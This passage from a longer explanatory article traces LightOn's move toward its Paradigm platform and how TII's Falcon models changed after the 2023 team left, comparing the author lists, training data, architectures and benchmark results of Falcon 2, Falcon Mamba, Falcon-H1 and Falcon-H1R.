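LightOn gave Alfred away but kept a more advanced version for Paradigm, its platform for companies and public bodies that want to use language models while keeping control of their data. Alfred could summarise documents, answer questions about them and help users write better prompts. By building Alfred on Falcon-40B, LightOn avoided the cost of pretraining a model of that size for Paradigm.

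Losing its main customer changed LightOn at least as much as losing staff. In the first half of 2024, its largest customer accounted for only 33% of sales and the next largest for 22%. LightOn attributed its earlier dependence on one client to Forge, which it had sold for flat fees or over short periods. It now hoped to rely on annual licences for Paradigm.

When LightOn listed on the Paris stock exchange in November 2024, it planned to hire about 50 people by 2027 and add languages to Alfred. It still counted the Middle East, along with Europe, among its priority markets. It also told investors that it depended heavily on its co-founders Carron and Daudet and had no insurance against losing them.

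## What Falcon kept and changed after the departures

TII released Falcon-180B in September 2023, after several members of the LightOn group had reportedly moved to Hugging Face. The release is weak evidence of what TII could do without them, because training had finished in the first half of the year, before the moves. At most, the remaining staff may have prepared the chat version that TII also published, which *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) describes as a variant trained further on instructions and conversations. The models that TII later trained from scratch are better evidence of what the remaining staff could do.

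### A second team

The fourteen names on the 2023 paper can be compared with the author lists of four technical reports on later models. *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (Malartic, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) introduced the second generation. *Falcon Mamba* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2024) described a model with a new architecture, and *Falcon-H1* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2025) described models that combine that architecture with the old one. *Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) described training one of the Falcon-H1 models to work through problems step by step.

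| Model | Date of report | Authors | Authors also on the 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 2 (11B) | July 2024 | 17 | 3 (Malartic, Cojocaru, Alobeidli) |
| Falcon Mamba (7B) | October 2024 | 7 | 0 |
| Falcon-H1 (0.5B to 34B) | July 2025 | 27 | 1 (Cojocaru) |
| Falcon-H1R (7B) | January 2026 | 10 | 0 |

Falcon 3, a series from December 2024, is missing because TII released it without a comparable report.

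None of the five LightOn authors appears on any of the four author lists. The June 2023 preprint listed four people under TII, including Malartic, Cojocaru and Alobeidli. Malartic, who had worked on six of the thirteen tasks in the first series, is the first author on Falcon 2. That list is not alphabetical, so he probably led the work.

A different group took over within months. The seven Falcon Mamba authors are the first seven names on the Falcon-H1 author list nine months later, and eight of the ten Falcon-H1R authors had worked on Falcon-H1. Hakim Hacid is the only person on all four author lists. He is last on three of them, a place research papers often give to the senior person in charge, so he most likely took over directing Falcon from Launay, Almazrouei and Debbah.

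These counts are weak evidence of who was still at TII. The 2023 paper listed at least four people who had already left, and someone missing from a later list may have moved to another project. A count of zero also doesn't mean that earlier staff contributed nothing, since the Falcon Mamba team trained mostly on data that Malartic and colleagues had prepared for Falcon 2.

### What Falcon 2 inherited

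Falcon 2 was a smaller model that largely followed the 2023 recipe. RefinedWeb supplied about 86% of the text in the main training stage, slightly more than the 84% for Falcon-180B. The share of text in languages other than English more than doubled, to 17%. RefinedWeb's quality rules had been written for English, so Malartic and colleagues adapted them by hand to ten other languages. The adapted rules removed a further 6 to 13% of the text in each language.

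The architecture also stayed close to the original. Falcon 2 has 60 layers, as many as Falcon-40B, but each is half as wide. It shares keys and values among groups of attention heads in the same way. It can process 8,192 tokens at once, four times as many as the first series.

Malartic and colleagues do not name Gigatron, the training code Pannier and Hesslow had written, but they write that they "added support" for a faster attention program, FlashAttention-2, to "our training routine". This suggests that they extended the existing code. FlashAttention-2 did not allow one of the 2023 team's methods, which was to train on a branching online discussion as a whole by controlling which messages each reply could draw on. The team instead copied out every branch as a separate thread and set the training program to ignore the repeated messages. This added at most about 6% to the computation, which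 the faster attention program made up for. Whoever made these changes understood the code well enough to alter it without Pannier and Hesslow.

Malartic and colleagues report that Falcon 2 surpassed Falcon-40B with about a quarter as many parameters. Falcon 2 averaged 64.3% on the six tests of Hugging Face's ranking, compared with 57.3% for Falcon-40B, an average calculated from their figures. Almost all of the gain came from two tests. The score on school mathematics problems rose from 21% to 54%, and the score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 42% to 53%. Falcon-40B still scored higher on everyday common sense and science questions.

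The improvement in mathematics also came late. Falcon 2 scored 22% on the mathematics test after five trillion tokens. It reached 54% after a last stage of 500 billion tokens, in which the team made several passes over selected high-quality general, technical, code, mathematical and reasoning text. RefinedWeb's builders had doubted that web pages would be enough for mathematics, and this result supports their doubt. The last stage was mostly in English, however, and it made the model's summaries in other languages worse.

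### From attention to a running state

In a 2023 paper, Almazrouei and colleagues explained that they had decided against state-space models, an alternative to the Transformer design used in nearly all large language models, because nobody had shown that they worked at scale. Within a year, TII had trained a state-space model with seven billion parameters.

A Transformer works by attention. To produce each new token, it compares the current position with the stored keys and values of every earlier token, so memory and work per token grow with the length of the text. A state-space model keeps a running state of fixed size and updates it after each token. In simplified form,

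hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and yₜ = Cₜhₜ,

where xₜ is the input at token t, hₜ is the state and yₜ is the output. A controls how much of the old state survives, B how much of the new input enters, and C what the model reads out. In Mamba, the version TII used, these quantities depend partly on the current token, so the model can keep a name, for example, and let filler words fade.

The published dimensions of the two models show how much memory this saves. Falcon 2 stores 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 122,880 numbers for every token it reads. At two bytes per number, that comes to 2 gigabytes for a text of 8,192 tokens. Falcon Mamba's state has 64 × 8,192 × 16 numbers, about 8.4 million, and takes up 17 megabytes regardless of the text's length.

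A fixed state cannot preserve every detail, and earlier studies had found pure Mamba models weaker than Transformers at copying text and at learning from examples in the prompt. Zuo and colleagues found that including a small amount of instruction data in pretraining helped Falcon Mamba retrieve information from its prompt. Falcon Mamba averaged 64.1% on six tests, compared with 64.3% for Falcon 2 and 62.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. But Llama led by 66% to 62% on one of the six, a broad set of exam questions called MMLU. A pure state-space model could therefore compete at this size, though its lead over Llama depended on the choice of tests.

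Falcon Mamba kept the tokenizer of the first series and still drew its web text mainly from RefinedWeb. In the last stage of training, the team also used part of FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset that Penedo had helped build at Hugging Face after leaving. Training was simpler than in 2023. The team gave each of 256 Nvidia H100 processors different text and divided the optimizer's data among them, without splitting the model's layers as Gigatron had done for the larger models.

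Falcon-H1 combined the two designs. In each block, attention and a newer version of Mamba process the same input side by side, and the model merges their outputs. Most other hybrids alternate the two in separate layers. Attention can retrieve exact details from earlier in the text, while the Mamba part handles long passages with less computation. The designers can choose how much of each to include. According to Zuo and colleagues, the Falcon-H1 models can process up to 256,000 tokens, 125 times the limit of the first series.

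The training data changed as much as the architecture. According to a third-party summary of *Falcon-H1*, raw web pages made up only 12 to 15% of the mixture by the end of training for the large models, which emphasized code, mathematics and rewritten high-quality text. In the first series, RefinedWeb had supplied more than four fifths of the data. The summary does not mention RefinedWeb, so some of the remaining web text may still come from it, but TII had dropped the idea that a model could be trained almost entirely on carefully cleaned web pages.

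The same summary describes five ways of dividing the training among processors, including the three Gigatron used. One of the two additions runs the attention and Mamba parts on separate processors at the same time. TII later made its design usable in other people's software by adding the parallel layer to Nvidia's open training library and writing tools to move finished models in and out of it, according to Nvidia's *Implementing Falcon-H1 Hybrid Architecture in NVIDIA Megatron Core* (2026).

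### Why the models became smaller

The table compares three later models with Falcon-180B. The computation figures for the later models use the Noor team's approximation, C = 6ND, which is rougher for the two models with Mamba layers.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Computation, in petaflop-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 19 | 43,500 |
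| Falcon 2 | 11 billion | 5.5 trillion | 500 | about 4,200 |
| Falcon Mamba | 7.3 billion | 5.8 trillion | about 800 | about 2,900 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 34 billion | up to 18 trillion | up to 530 | up to 42,500 |

If the 34B model in the last row trained on the full 18 trillion tokens, TII used almost as much computation on it as on Falcon-180B, which is more than five times the size. A lack of processors is therefore very unlikely to be the reason Falcon was still small in 2025. It may have been a reason in 2024, when the Falcon 2 team used 1,024 to 1,280 A100 processors, compared with up to 4,096 for Falcon-180B. TII has not said whether it could have rented more processors.

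TII's explanation is that smaller models are more useful. Malartic and colleagues wanted Falcon 2 to be easier to use and build into other products, and designed it to run on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. They also pointed to Llama 2, Mistral 7B and other models whose developers had improved small models by training them for longer. A small model costs more to train this way than with the 2023 balance of size and text, but it is cheaper to run than a larger model.

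*A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* offered outside support for this view. It reported that Falcon-180B needed at least 320 gigabytes of memory to run well, compared with 40 for Falcon-40B and 15 for Falcon-7B. It considered this a notable drawback, since one of the main attractions of open models is that people can run them on their own hardware.

The effect of losing staff is harder to assess. The 2023 paper lists only members of the LightOn group for pretraining, so TII had lost the people with the most experience of running it. In the next large run, Falcon 2's training error jumped repeatedly, and the team had to go back to saved versions and skip data. Malartic and colleagues attribute the jumps to the model's shape, which was deep for its width. They made the jumps less frequent by doubling the batch size (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments)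 four times. Inexperience may have contributed to these problems, but an experienced team could have had them with the same design. The departures may help explain why TII's next model was so much smaller than Falcon-180B, but not why TII stayed with smaller models after it had assembled a team able to train Falcon-H1.

Falcon's rivals did more to change its standing. Almazrouei and colleagues had placed Falcon-180B in the world's top three, beside OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-Large. Less than a year later, TII compared Falcon 2 with models of seven or eight billion parameters from Mistral, Meta and Google. Meta's Llama 3 8B, though smaller, scored 67% on MMLU, while Falcon 2 scored 58%. TII also judged Falcon-H1-34B relative to its size, claiming that it matched or beat open models with up to about 70 billion parameters.

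The best-supported explanation is therefore that TII chose to compete on efficiency while other developers were releasing strong open models of every size. It may have done so partly because it had concluded that it could no longer keep up with the largest models. TII's arguments for small models don't rule this out, since they would be much the same either way.

### Falcon in late 2026

TII has continued in the same direction with Falcon-H1R, which writes out its reasoning before answering. It can try the same problem many times in parallel while a program drops the less confident attempts. The hybrid design suits this because each attempt uses less memory. Chaabane and colleagues argue that pretraining is yielding slower progress because it needs extreme amounts of computation and good human-written text is limited. They prefer to use computation when the model answers.

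To make Falcon-H1R, the team trained Falcon-H1-7B further on 3.1 million examples, many with long solutions generated by other models, and then rewarded it for good answers. Falcon-H1R scored 83% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and 97% with the parallel method. Chaabane and colleagues attribute most of the gain in reasoning to the examples. The first Falcon team had mostly put off this kind of further training, but by 2026 TII was using it to build new models.

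Outside researchers have studied the design. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) used Falcon-H1-0.5B to represent hybrids that run attention and Mamba in parallel, and switched off each part in each of its 36 layers to see what was lost. The study used models with under a billion parameters so that it could test every layer on one processor. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested whether the 0.5B and 3B models could draft text quickly with their attention switched off. Both studies compared Falcon with a hybrid from Alibaba's Qwen family. Their use of Falcon-H1 is evidence that it is a useful example of its type, but not that it outperforms its rivals.

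TII has also returned to Arabic, where its work with LightOn began. It announced Arabic hybrid models with 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters in *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (Technology Innovation Institute, 2026). For these models, it rebuilt its data pipeline and replaced the rule-based filtering that RefinedWeb had relied on. In October 2026, Alsuwaidi's *Falcon-Emirati* (2026) presented a model for Emirati dialect and culture, which has 7 billion parameters according to Al-Ittihad's *"الابتكار التكنولوجي" يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). The day after Alsuwaidi's post, Muneer, Saraf and Gundluru's *Introducing Falcon ASR* (2026) added a speech recognition model, with Hacid among the contributors.

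TII has competition for this market even in Abu Dhabi. Later in October, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the company Inception42 launched Jais 3, according to *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026). The Jais platform can transcribe standard Arabic and dialects from 19 Arab countries.
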